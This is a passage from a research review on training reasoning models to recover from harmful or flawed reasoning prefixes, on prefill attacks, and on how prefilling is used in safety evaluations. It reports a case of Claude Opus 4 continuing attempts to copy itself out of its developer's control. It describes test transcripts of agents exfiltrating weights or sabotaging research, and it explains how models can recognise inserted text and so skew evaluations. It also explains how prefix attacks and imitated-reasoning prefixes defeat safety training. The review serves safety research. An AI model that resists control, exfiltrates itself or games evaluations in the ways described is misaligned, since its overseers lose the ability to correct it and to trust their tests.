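RECAP-trained models are almost as safe when they have no chance to reflect before answering. The ordinary models lose much more safety, although they reflect less often. This suggests that RECAP mainly teaches a model to base its answer on the request, regardless of the reasoning, and that the reflective sentences are partly a by-product. Some models may also have resumed reasoning inside the answer, since Peng and colleagues did nothing to prevent this.

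However, StrongREJECT requests are plainly harmful, so a model can recognise them with little reasoning. Reflection may matter more for jailbreaks, where the harm is harder to see. *RAPO* (2026), which proposes another training method, treats a safety judgement in the chain of thought as context that steers the text after it. It argues that such judgements fail when a request is complex and the reasoning is long but contains few of them. If that is right, the extra reflection on WildJailbreak could be helping the model respond safely.

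Experiments show that inserting corrective text into a model's reasoning can change the outcome. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* monitors the reasoning with a safety model and adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" when the score falls too low. For LlamaV-o1, a model that reasons about images and text, this reduced attack success on one jailbreak benchmark from 63.33% to 5.74%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. But the phrase both prompts the model to reconsider and reminds it about safety, so the experiment doesn't show that reconsidering matters more than the reminder. It also doesn't show that the sentences a RECAP-trained model writes by itself have the same effect.

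One could test whether those reflective sentences affect the answer by cutting RECAP outputs just before and just after the first one and sampling new answers from both points. Ri and colleagues ran a similar test on other models and found that most apparent changes of direction made no significant difference. For RECAP, the test should use jailbreak prompts as well as flawed prefixes, since results could well differ between the two.

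### How far to trust the judges

GPT-4o did most of the scoring in these tests, while IBM's Granite Guardian provided the safety reward during training. Using a different judge is important because a model can learn to score well on the classifier that rewards it without becoming safer. Peng and colleagues also had three people rate 250 answers from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Rater | DAPO | RECAP | Agreement with people (κ) |
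|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 92.8 | |
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 93.6 | 0.83 |
| Granite Guardian | 81.6 | 92.8 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 | 92.0 | 0.76 |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. All the raters found a gain of about 11 points, so RECAP's advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of the judge. About one answer in eight was unsafe, so a κ of 0.83 means GPT-4o disagreed with the human majority on roughly 4% of answers. A difference between scores of 98% and 99% therefore means little. The check covered only safety, so the helpfulness and reflection scores depend on GPT-4o alone.

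### Successors and newer models

The published results for RECAP cover only these two models, which have at most 14 billion parameters and had weak safety to begin with. Peng and colleagues list the work as in submission, so peer reviewers may not have approved it yet. Other groups have since used RECAP as a baseline or a starting point, though mostly to argue for their own methods.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, object that RECAP's prefixes are fixed and come from another model, so they don't cover the mistakes the trained model makes. Their method collects unsafe openings from the model's own rollouts. A separate safety model checks each chain of thought token by token. When it flags two tokens in a row, the method cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores what came before. During training, the model continues from these openings and is rewarded for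 recovering. New failures replace the oldest ones, so the collection changes as the model improves.

The researchers trained three models, including Qwen3-8B, on 3,000 requests. They report that Self-ReSET recovers from unsafe reasoning better than the baselines, including RECAP, and helps most against unfamiliar jailbreaks. This is useful outside evidence, but researchers usually have more reason to tune their own method carefully than a competitor's.

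Self-ReSET may also suit jailbreaks better than prefix attacks, because a jailbreak works through reasoning that the model writes itself, which is what the method collects. A prefix attacker can insert an opening that the model would hardly ever write, so the method would rarely collect it. RECAP's prefixes, which come from outside the model, could cover some of these cases. Self-ReSET collects only unsafe openings, so it gives the model no practice at recovering from over-cautious ones.

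Two other methods use different training signals. Zhang's *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* replaces steps toward compliance with safety reminders and trains on pairs of the resulting outputs, which reduced harmfulness by more than 30% relative to supervised and reinforcement learning baselines. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model toward refusal so that it writes its own safety reasoning, then trains it on that text. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, but ThinkSafe greatly increased Qwen3-8B's over-refusal when Ri and colleagues tested it on harder requests. RECAP's low over-refusal needs an independent test on equally hard requests.

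Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, criticise RECAP for rewarding only the final answer, which can leave unsafe reasoning before a safe answer. Their method, SARA, keeps flawed prefixes on half of the training data but also rewards safe reasoning. They count reasoning as safe if it contains a sentence that recognises the harm and acts on it, or if a classifier judges the whole text safe. A model could satisfy this rule with one sentence late in its reasoning, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean it writes less harmful text.

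Before training anything, they tested several existing models, including some newer than those Peng and colleagues used. The table shows the percentages of safe reasoning and safe answers on StrongREJECT, without and then with a harmful prefix.

| Model | Safe reasoning | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Llama, 8B | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen2, 14B | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 |
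| DeepSeek distilled Qwen3, 8B | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 |
| Gemma 4, 8B | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 |

In the first two models, the ones Peng and colleagues trained, the prefix reduced safe answers by only 3 and 7 points. Peng and colleagues had found drops of 13 and about 20 points. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the size of the effect clearly depends on the setup.

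Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between reasoning and answers to rewards that depend only on the answer. They support this by showing that the internal states of three models separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. But by the start of the answer, the model has also processed a whole chain of thought about the request, which alone could explain the clearer separation. Two of the three models are also distilled, so they were not themselves trained with rewards.

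The results for Gemma 4 suggest that RECAP would improve some newer models less. Without recovery training, Gemma 4 answered 97.4% of StrongREJECT requests safely even with a harmful prefix, so a reward for safe final answers could add at most about 3 points there. On 500 harmful requests from the SafeChain dataset, it scored only 72.4% without a prefix and 65.6% with one. Harder requests like these would be a better test of whether RECAP still helps a model that already refuses most plain ones.

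## The same training applied to mathematics

RECAP adds no prefixes to its mathematics problems. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) uses flawed prefixes on mathematics to help a model learn more from problems it already solves almost every time. Rollouts on these problems hardly ever differ in reward, as with harmful requests that a model already refuses, and harder problems are expensive to collect. Failure-prefix conditioning starts the rollouts partway through one of the model's rare failed attempts, which makes failure common again.

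### From failed attempts to training prompts

Kim and colleagues used the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They prepared the data and trained in four steps:

1. The model attempts every problem 128 times. It solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Only the second group is useful here, because each of its problems has at least one failed attempt.
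2. For each of these 2,147 problems, they take one failed attempt and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues 32 times from each of the nine prefixes. They keep the prefix whose success rate is closest to 50%.
4. They place that prefix at the start of the chain of thought and run reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. As in RECAP, the loss ignores the prefix.

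Suppose a failed attempt is 2,000 tokens long. If the model recovers in 90% of runs when continuing from the first 400 tokens, 52% from the first 1,000 and 20% from the first 1,400, the method keeps the first 1,000 as the prefix. Every training problem gets a prefix, whereas RECAP leaves about half of its harmful requests without one.

The preparation uses a lot of tokens, with 3.32 billion in the first step and 1.94 billion in the third. Kim and colleagues estimate that sampling more selectively would reduce these to 0.64 billion and 0.11 billion. A simpler version skips the third step and truncates every failed attempt at the same fraction of its length.

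### How much signal a prefix adds

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 at 99% success and 0.25 at 50%, about 25 times as much.

The variance matters because it determines how strongly training changes the model. If each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average, p, a success has an advantage of 1 − p and happens with probability p. Successes therefore make their tokens more likely with a total strength of p(1 − p), and failures make theirs less likely with the same strength. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), so the strength becomes √(p(1 − p)). This is about 0.1 at 99% success and 0.5 at 50%, only a fivefold increase.

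Kim and colleagues derive the square-root version. But they trained with Dr.GRPO, a variant that normally leaves out the division. If their software left it out, the variance itself is the better measure for their runs. Their problems had success rates from 121/128 to 127/128, so a prefix that brought the rate to 50% raised the variance by a factor of 5 to 32.

The variance changes slowly around its peak, so the exact target success rate shouldn't matter much. At 25% or 75% success, the variance is still 0.1875, three quarters of the maximum. These figures describe only how much the model learns on problems with prefixes. Improvement on problems without prefixes has to be measured separately.

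### Results on ordinary problems

Kim and colleagues tested the models without prefixes on MATH500 and four sets of competition problems, with 32 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column averages all five tests.

| Training data | Problems | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 83.5 | 24.0 | 40.6 |
| All of MATH | 7,500 | 84.5 | 24.2 | 40.9 |
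| Nearly always solved, no prefixes | 2,147 | 84.3 | 24.0 | 40.7 |
| Nearly always solved, failure prefixes | 2,147 | 86.6 | 27.1 | 44.5 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 2,147 | 85.7 | 26.2 | 44.0 |
| Less often solved | 2,898 | 86.0 | 25.7 | 41.7 |
| Less often solved, plus failure prefixes | 5,045 | 85.7 | 25.8 | 42.3 |

Training on the same 2,147 problems raised scores by 3.9 points with prefixes and by almost nothing without them. Targets of 25% and 75% gave averages of 44.2 and 43.9, and cutting every attempt at half its length gave 44.3, so choosing the length carefully in the third step seems to add little.

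The most informative comparison is with medium-difficulty problems from a harder dataset, which the model solved about half the time unaided. Training on these produced nearly the same gain, and raising the length limit for their longer solutions brought the average to 44.4. The benefit on ordinary problems therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the training problems, with practice at recovery adding little or nothing. The same may be true of RECAP's gains on jailbreaks.

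Adding the problems that the model solved less often to the prefixed ones lowered the average from 44.5 to 42.3, even though training on those problems alone helped a little. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of them soon become too easy. If the two runs had the same number of steps, the model would also have seen each prefixed problem less than half as often. The table has no error bars, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

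After 600 steps the average stopped rising. Kim and colleagues then collected new prefixes from the improved model's failures and trained for another 600 steps, which raised the average by half a point to 45.0. Continuing with the old prefixes brought no improvement. The gain is small, but it fits the idea behind Self-ReSET that prefixes should change as the model does.

### Misleading and correct prefixes

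To measure recovery directly, Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH500 questions that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They cut one of each model's own failed attempts at nine points and let the model continue. Accuracy fell as the prefix grew longer in every model, but much more slowly in those trained on failure prefixes. They then repeated the test with the model's own correct attempts. The table shows accuracy without a prefix and after the first 30% of an attempt. (The medium-difficulty model's 36.2 follows from its reported drop of 16.9 points.)

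| Model | No prefix | 30% of a failed attempt | 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Nearly always solved, no prefixes | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failure prefixes, 50% target | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failure prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

In mathematics, practice at recovering from misleading prefixes does make a difference. When no prefix was given, the model trained on medium-difficulty problems scored about as well as the others, but its score dropped the most after a misleading prefix.

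The models trained on failure prefixes also gained only about 12 points from a correct opening, compared with 20 for the starting model. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off. The trained models scored about 5 points below the starting model after a correct opening and 9 to 11 points above it after a misleading one. If these figures held for any mixture of good and bad openings, the model trained with the 50% target would do better than the starting model as long as fewer than about 64% of the openings were correct. Above that share, the starting model would do better, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model with good prefixes.

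The trade-off is partly built into the test, because each model continues its own attempts. If a model solves a question half the time and a test cuts all its attempts after the same number of tokens, half of the openings belong to correct attempts and half to failed ones. The average accuracy when the model continues from these openings must then be 50%, so if accuracy falls by 10 points after the failed openings, it must rise by 10 after the correct ones. The measured figures don't balance exactly, because the actual test cuts at a percentage of each attempt's length and averages over questions of different difficulty. But a model whose result depends less on its opening will still lose less from bad openings and gain less from good ones. Giving every model the same set of prefixes would show more clearly whether the training makes a model abandon sound work.

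A plausible explanation is that the model learns to ignore the prefix and start over. It already solves the training problems from scratch at least 94% of the time, so this would earn it nearly full reward. Nothing in the data discourages restarting, because no training prefix comes from a correct attempt. Counting how often the trained models restart after a correct prefix would test this explanation.

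### Failures from a weaker model

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, take the failed attempts from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and train Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They also adjust each prefix during training. If r is the fraction of the failed attempt that the model sees and a is the share of the 16 rollouts that recover, the next fraction is

r + 0.2 × (a − 0.75),

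kept between 0 and 0.5. With r at 0.20, it rises to 0.25 if all the rollouts recover and falls to 0.15 if half do. When a problem's fraction stops changing much, a new problem replaces it.

This raised the average over five reasoning tests from 39.6 to 42.2 for the smaller model and from 43.0 to 44.9 for the larger one, compared with plain GRPO. Prefixes from the smaller model's own earlier failures raised its average only to 40.7. They disrupted the model more at first than the weaker model's failures did, but it learned to recover from them sooner. Prefixes of random tokens gave 40.5, about a third of the full gain, though this improvement could be due to chance.

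Responses during training also averaged 1,843 tokens, compared with 974 under plain GRPO. Xu and colleagues see the extra length as a sign of more careful reasoning. But longer reasoning often helps in mathematics anyway, so the length itself may account for part of the gain.

Training with prefixes from the weak model's correct attempts scored 36.6 and 39.6 for the two models, lower than training without prefixes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from recovery, not from prefixes alone. Correct prefixes also make fairly easy problems easier, which leaves less to learn. If this comparison kept the same rule for prefix length, the rule would have worked against its purpose by showing the model more of the solution whenever it was already succeeding.

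### Starting from correct partial solutions

Correct prefixes are more useful on problems that a model almost never solves. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that a distilled Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct solution for each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on these prefixed problems together with the originals. Accuracy on AIME 2025 without prefixes rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

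The model improved on the original problems even when trained only on the prefixed versions. It could also abandon a method it was shown. On one problem, over half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training, the model gradually switched to Dirichlet's theorem, which it had used in fewer than 2% of continuations at the start.

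In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed at least once. They put this opening in the prompt with an instruction to continue it, so it is not a prefix by the definitions used here. Of the problems that the model had failed 128 times, it solved 42.5% within 16 attempts after this training and 32.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

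Qu and colleagues also tried telling the model not to repeat or refer to any of the supplied text. It then did better on problems with the partial solution but worse on those without it. They argue that the model learns to reach the supplied steps by itself by going back over them.

Both methods leave the supplied text out of the loss. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes some of it. In each group of rollouts, one starts from part of a correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1, and the others start from the question alone. If the prefixed rollout does better than average, training reinforces both its prefix and its continuation.

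R1's wording can be very unlikely under the model being trained, so Huang and colleagues train on only the 20% of prefix tokens where the model's next-token predictions have the highest entropy. They also shorten the prefixes as training proceeds. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 51.8% on their mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for reinforcement learning alone and 48.2% for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The benefit disappeared when they left the prefix tokens out of the loss.

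That seems to conflict with the results of Setlur and colleagues, who always mask the prefix. But Huang and colleagues used a broad set of problems, many of which the model could already sometimes solve, and gave a prefix to only one rollout per group. On problems with no successes, even a masked prefix provides something to reinforce.

### Where mathematics differs from safety

A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, so these methods don't need a classifier to judge safety or helpfulness. No single response earns the reward on a whole class of problems, as a refusal can in safety training. To succeed after a bad prefix, the model has to solve the problem or reach the right answer through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

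The mistake in a mathematical prefix is harder to identify. Self-ReSET can cut an unsafe chain of thought where a safety model first flags it, but a wrong step in a proof may look like any other. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) avoid this problem by inserting an error at a known step in a correct chain and recomputing everything after it. Kim and colleagues choose their prefixes by success rate, which shows that an opening tends to lead to failure but doesn't identify the mistake. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't identify it either, which Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe as a weakness of training on such rewards in *Learning from Failures*. They also train models to correct their own failed attempts.

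Some prefixes contain no mistakes but take an approach that doesn't work. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for the sums of the coordinates of the points where a line crosses a cubic curve. The prefix correctly derives the equation 4x³ − 11x + 4 = 0, then tries one possible root after another without success. The trained model stops looking for individual roots and calculates their sum from the coefficients.

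*Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two errors in checking a step of reasoning: accepting a wrong step and rejecting a right one. The two tests by Kim and colleagues correspond only roughly to these errors, because a model can abandon a correct prefix for another valid method without making an error. Final accuracy shows whether switching methods helped, but not whether the model had a good reason to switch.

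All this evidence comes from fairly small models. Kim and colleagues tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter model, although they expect the method to matter most for frontier models, which have the fewest unsolved training problems left.

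## Where the attack and the training use conflict

Like attackers, developers and safety researchers write into a model's reasoning, developers to steer the model and researchers to test it. Recovery training also depends on inserted text. Anything that makes such text less effective or harder to insert can therefore hinder steering, testing and recovery training as well as attacks. These side effects are well documented in some cases and mostly inferred in others.

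### Overriding an attacker's opening and a developer's

A model that has learned to override flawed reasoning may also override an opening that its developer wants it to follow. The best measurement of this comes from mathematics, where models trained on failed attempts gained less from a correct opening than the original model did.

The way RECAP trains a model suggests that it could make the model less safe in some cases. RECAP rewards a model for its answer to the request, and every prefix in the training data leads away from a good answer, so the model is never rewarded for using what a prefix contains. Suppose a company runs a homework service and opens each chain of thought with a note that the users are under 13. The right answer to some requests depends on that note, and a model that has learned to judge only the request might ignore it.

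Developers who use safe openings probably lose less from the training. On a plainly harmful request, the opening and the training both steer the model toward a safe answer. RECAP-trained models also answered nearly every StrongREJECT request safely without any opening, so a safe opening could add little. On a harmless request, ignoring a safe opening may even improve the response, since such openings caused many needless refusals in the 2026 tests.

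Mid-task corrections are a more serious problem. AI control is a set of methods for keeping a model safe to use even if it is working against its operators. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods often rely on editing or replacing an untrusted model's output and letting the model continue from the new version. A model that treats inserted text as something to recover from might return to its original plan.

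Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of warning a model instead of training it. They had Claude Opus 4.5 continue from text that argued for the option it normally rejects in an everyday choice, such as tea or coffee. When a system message warned that some of its text might come from someone else, the model abandoned the inserted view more often, by 17 to 45 percentage points depending on which of three places the text appeared in. In one of those places, the warning also made the model more likely to abandon answers it really had given, in 12% of cases compared with 1% without the warning.

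The best reply to the worry about steerability comes from the same experiments. The more consistently Claude Opus 4.5 chose an option without a prefill, the more often it returned to that option after a prefill that favored another. When the prefill contained imitated reasoning, the model resisted 48.7% of the time on everyday choices and 86.8% of the time on questions about ethics and its own conduct. It was easiest to steer where it had no firm view, which is where a developer's instruction ought to count most. It is unclear whether recovery training keeps this pattern, because Claude Opus 4.5's training is not public and may have little in common with RECAP.

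One could test this directly by measuring how much an opening changes the outcome of a request x:

G(x) = P(refusal | x, cautious opening) − P(refusal | x, permissive opening).

The right answer to a request to build a bomb or to stop a Python process depends only on the request, so G should be close to zero. For a question about drug doses, the right answer might differ between a hospital and a children's service, and G should be large if the opening names the setting. The test would compare the RECAP and DAPO versions of the same model on both kinds of request, using identical openings. If RECAP lowers G only where the answer depends on the request alone, it makes the model more robust without making it less responsive to the setting.

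Even if RECAP lowers G everywhere, developers could still put the same text in the system message, so the test should also include that placement. In the earlier experiment with reminders to ignore unrelated instructions, a reminder in the prompt worked about as well as one in the reasoning. Developers might therefore lose the convenience of putting instructions in the reasoning but keep most of their control over the model.

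### Testing a model that may recognise inserted text

Safety researchers use prefilling to see how a model behaves in situations that are too rare to wait for. Wang and colleagues describe one such test, which uses 500 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, such as copying model weights out of a company or sabotaging research. The researchers cut each transcript shortly before another bad step and let the model under test continue. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

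A good score is hard to interpret if the model recognises that it did not write the earlier messages. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 about this after the continuation, it denied writing the messages in 88% of the transcripts.

Write a for the share of transcripts in which the model recognises the text as foreign, b for its rate of misconduct in those cases, and c for its rate of misconduct when it takes the text for its own. The test measures

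B = a × b + (1 − a) × c.

In real use, the model's earlier steps are its own, so the important quantity is c. Suppose that a is 88%, so the model takes 12% of the transcripts for its own, and that the test finds misconduct in 6% of all cases (an invented figure). Then c would be 0.06/0.12, or 50%, if all the misconduct came from the transcripts the model took for its own, and zero if none of it did. The test alone can't show where in that range c lies. A high rate of misconduct would be easier to interpret, because a model that continues a harmful plan is a problem even if it didn't begin the plan.

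The 88% may be too high. The researchers had no transcripts of Claude's own serious misconduct, so they couldn't count false alarms. They also asked the question after the continuation, in which the model had often declined to go on, and that may have made it more likely to disown the earlier text. On ordinary programming transcripts, the later Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work.

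### Separating awareness from refusal

A model can reject an inserted passage because it recognises the passage as foreign or because it objects to the content. To separate these two causes, Wang and colleagues wanted content that no model would object to. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 distinct questions about everyday preferences, with seven wordings of each. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Eight models had enough such questions: three from Anthropic, two of Google's Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

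They then inserted text that argued either for the model's usual choice or against it, in one of three positions. It could be the start of some reasoning, the start of the answer, or a whole earlier reply followed by a request for a final decision. For each run they recorded two results:

- Resistance means that the model's final choice went against the inserted text.
- Detection means that the model answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether all its earlier text was its own. It had to reply at once, without reasoning.

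The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text contained an argument against the model's usual choice. For the second column of numbers, the writer of that text had five of the model's real answers to imitate.

| Position of the text | Detected (%) | Detected, imitated style (%) | Resisted but not detected (%) | Detected but followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning | 34 | 6 | 25 | 11 |
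| Start of answer | 35 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Earlier reply | 9 | 0 | 28 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned text that it had written, but it missed about two thirds of the inserted reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was still 67.6%, because Wang and colleagues calculate this measure by averaging the share of inserted texts that a model flags and the share of its own texts that it accepts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the inserted reasoning. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder, flagged almost none.

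These are cautious estimates, since detection depends heavily on the question. Claude Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy at detecting inserted reasoning rose to 96% when it could reason before replying. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention prefill attacks.

Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases where reasoning was inserted. In about half of those cases, it then claimed the inserted text as its own. So a model can depart from inserted reasoning without recognising, or at least without reporting, that someone else wrote it. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

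Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. Having another model reword the inserted text while keeping its argument multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by almost 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had little consistent effect on resistance. When the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice instead of for it, Claude Opus 4.5's odds of resistance were 32 times higher, but its odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher.

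Part of that difference of 32 comes from how resistance is defined. When the inserted text argues for the model's usual choice, the model can resist only by giving up its own preference, which it has little reason to do. Even a model that could not recognise inserted text would show a large difference. The figure is therefore better evidence that models keep their preferences than that they notice the insertion.

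The results on the 331 more serious questions, about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning far more often on these questions, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called its earlier words a mistake, and it almost never attributed those words to someone else.

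A closely related model can resist well without detecting the prefill, which weakens the suggestion by Brůna and colleagues that prefill awareness explains Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to their attacks.

These findings have two limits. First, the Claude models did not accept a prefix in their real chain of thought, so the researchers put an imitation reasoning block at the start of the visible answer, which counts as an answer prefix under the definitions used here. Second, the model's explanations for flagging such text may not match the cues it uses. It mentioned unusual structure in 97% of its explanations, typically the visible reasoning block, but in the published examples its untampered answers contain the same kind of block, and it never flagged those.

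### What evaluators can do about it

Models rarely mention foreign text unless someone asks. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one reply in each of 198 conversations with text from other sources and asked 14 models about it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced replies from original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the models were only asked to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies. An evaluator who waits for a model to object will therefore miss most of the tampering it could detect if asked.

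Irrelevant details can also reveal that text came from an evaluator. The researchers' software had attached tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and these tags appeared only in the raw data sent to the next model. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded.

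AI companies publish system cards, which report their tests of a new model. Wang and colleagues cite the 2026 cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as examples of evaluation that uses prefilling. They also describe a finding from the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that Claude Opus 4 would generally keep trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's control once it believed it had started. Anthropic saw this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. Because the result depended on that belief, a newer model could do better on the same test merely by recognising that it did not write the transcript.

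Recovery training adds to the difficulty because it gives the model practice at this kind of test. If a RECAP-trained model recovers from an inserted bad start, the training worked on inserted text, but the model may act differently after a bad start of its own. Testing it on openings from its own failed runs would come closer to measuring that.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, making inserted text more realistic, and measuring prefill awareness before a model's release. Evaluators could also compare a model's rate of misconduct on transcripts it flags with its rate on those it doesn't. If the rates are similar, recognition probably isn't distorting the result much. Writing inserted text to imitate five real answers nearly eliminated detection in Claude Opus 4.5, and seems the most useful of these tools. But imitations of a model's own reasoning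 were also the strongest reasoning prefixes in the FAR.AI attacks, so a better test set is also more useful to an attacker.

### Removing prefilling from hosted services

A company that hosts a model can stop prefix attacks on it by refusing prefixes, and Anthropic has largely done this. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling, saying that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results. Anthropic began withdrawing the feature with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Prompting best practices*. Its *Release notes* (2026) list the same change for Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October.

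Anthropic explains this by saying that models now follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary, and it suggests a replacement for each use. It doesn't present the change as a safety measure.

| What developers used a prefix for | What Anthropic suggests instead |
|---|---|
| Fixing the format, such as JSON | A feature that holds the answer to a given structure |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system message |
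| Getting past needless refusals | A clearly worded request |
| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes where it stopped |
| Renewing context in a long conversation | A reminder in the user's turn |

The structured format may well be better than the prefix it replaces, which fixes only the beginning of the answer. The row on refusals is different because a customer who prefills past a needless refusal and an attacker who prefills past a justified one are doing the same thing, so the provider can't allow one without the other. Anthropic answers that its models now refuse more appropriately. Over-refusal now matters more, because a customer who meets a needless refusal has lost one way around it.

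Anthropic has also restricted what customers can do with the chain of thought. Developers can no longer turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The service returns each piece of reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check on these blocks. If the system message, tools or earlier messages have changed since the model produced a block, the service returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, omits the block. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first. Since 9 November 2026, it has covered every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2.

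Anthropic's stated purpose for the check is to prevent distillation, in which another company trains its own model on Claude's reasoning without permission. But the check also relies on a record, kept by the provider's software, of where the reasoning came from and in what conversation. Language models have no such record, so without the check they would have to guess from the style.

Because of this, developers may need to rewrite programs that shorten a long conversation, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. If they let the service drop the affected blocks instead, the model loses its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens.

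When a provider withdraws prefilling, it also becomes harder for outside researchers to examine its newest models, for which prefix tests would be most informative. When Wang and colleagues looked for models to test, only 23 of 75 combinations of model and provider reliably continued a supplied sentence. Providers could keep most of the protection while giving approved evaluators access that ordinary customers don't have.

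Withdrawing prefill access does not protect open-weight models, where any protection has to be in the parameters. Withdrawing access and recovery training therefore mostly address different problems. A hosted model needs less recovery training against prefixes if only the company can write them, though the training may still help against jailbreaks that lead the model to write bad reasoning itself.

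### Keeping a stock of unsafe reasoning

Recovery training requires unsafe text for the model to recover from. RECAP used about 500 unsafe prefixes, totaling roughly 250,000 words. Peng and colleagues say the ideal source is a model with weak safety training or a "helpful-only" model, one that complies with any request.

The danger of such a collection depends first on what a reader could learn from it. RECAP's prefixes came from a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, so anyone could produce similar text and would gain little from a copy. If a company used a helpful-only version of its strongest model, the harmful reasoning would be much more capable and might include technical details that are hard to find elsewhere.

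The training text can also be used to attack the model it was meant to protect. Self-ReSET collects a model's own unsafe openings during training, which produces a file of passages, in the model's own style, that have led it to respond unsafely. Before the training has worked, these passages are close to ideal attack prefixes. Afterwards, they may still work on earlier versions of the model or on related models without the training. A developer should therefore protect the file about as carefully as the model's weights.

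Someone could also use the collection as ordinary training data. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to undo most of a chat model's safety training. Their examples contained complete answers, and unfinished reasoning might do less damage, but 500 long passages is still a lot of material. The same thing could happen by accident if the passages end up on a public website and another developer includes them in general training data without masking.

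Publication can also make evaluation less reliable. Wang and colleagues released their code and the 500 misconduct transcripts, which lets others repeat the test. If later models train on those transcripts, they may recognise them during testing, which would make good results less informative.

Researchers can publish much of their work without the unsafe text. Peng and colleagues have released their code. A description of the source model, the requests and the selection rule would let another group make equivalent prefixes. An attacker could use the description too, but would gain little if the source model is weak and public. It seems better to share prefixes from a strong model only with groups that agree to keep them private, and to delete them when training ends. Evaluators could publish some transcripts as examples and hold the rest back for testing.

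A developer could avoid much of the problem if recovery learned on harmless material carried over to safety. Failed mathematics attempts are plentiful and don't need restricted access. A developer could test for this transfer by training a model on failure prefixes in mathematics alone, then giving it unsafe prefixes on harmful requests. The earlier finding that models follow bad openings to a similar degree in both areas gives some hope, but a model could easily learn to recheck algebra without learning to reconsider a dangerous request.

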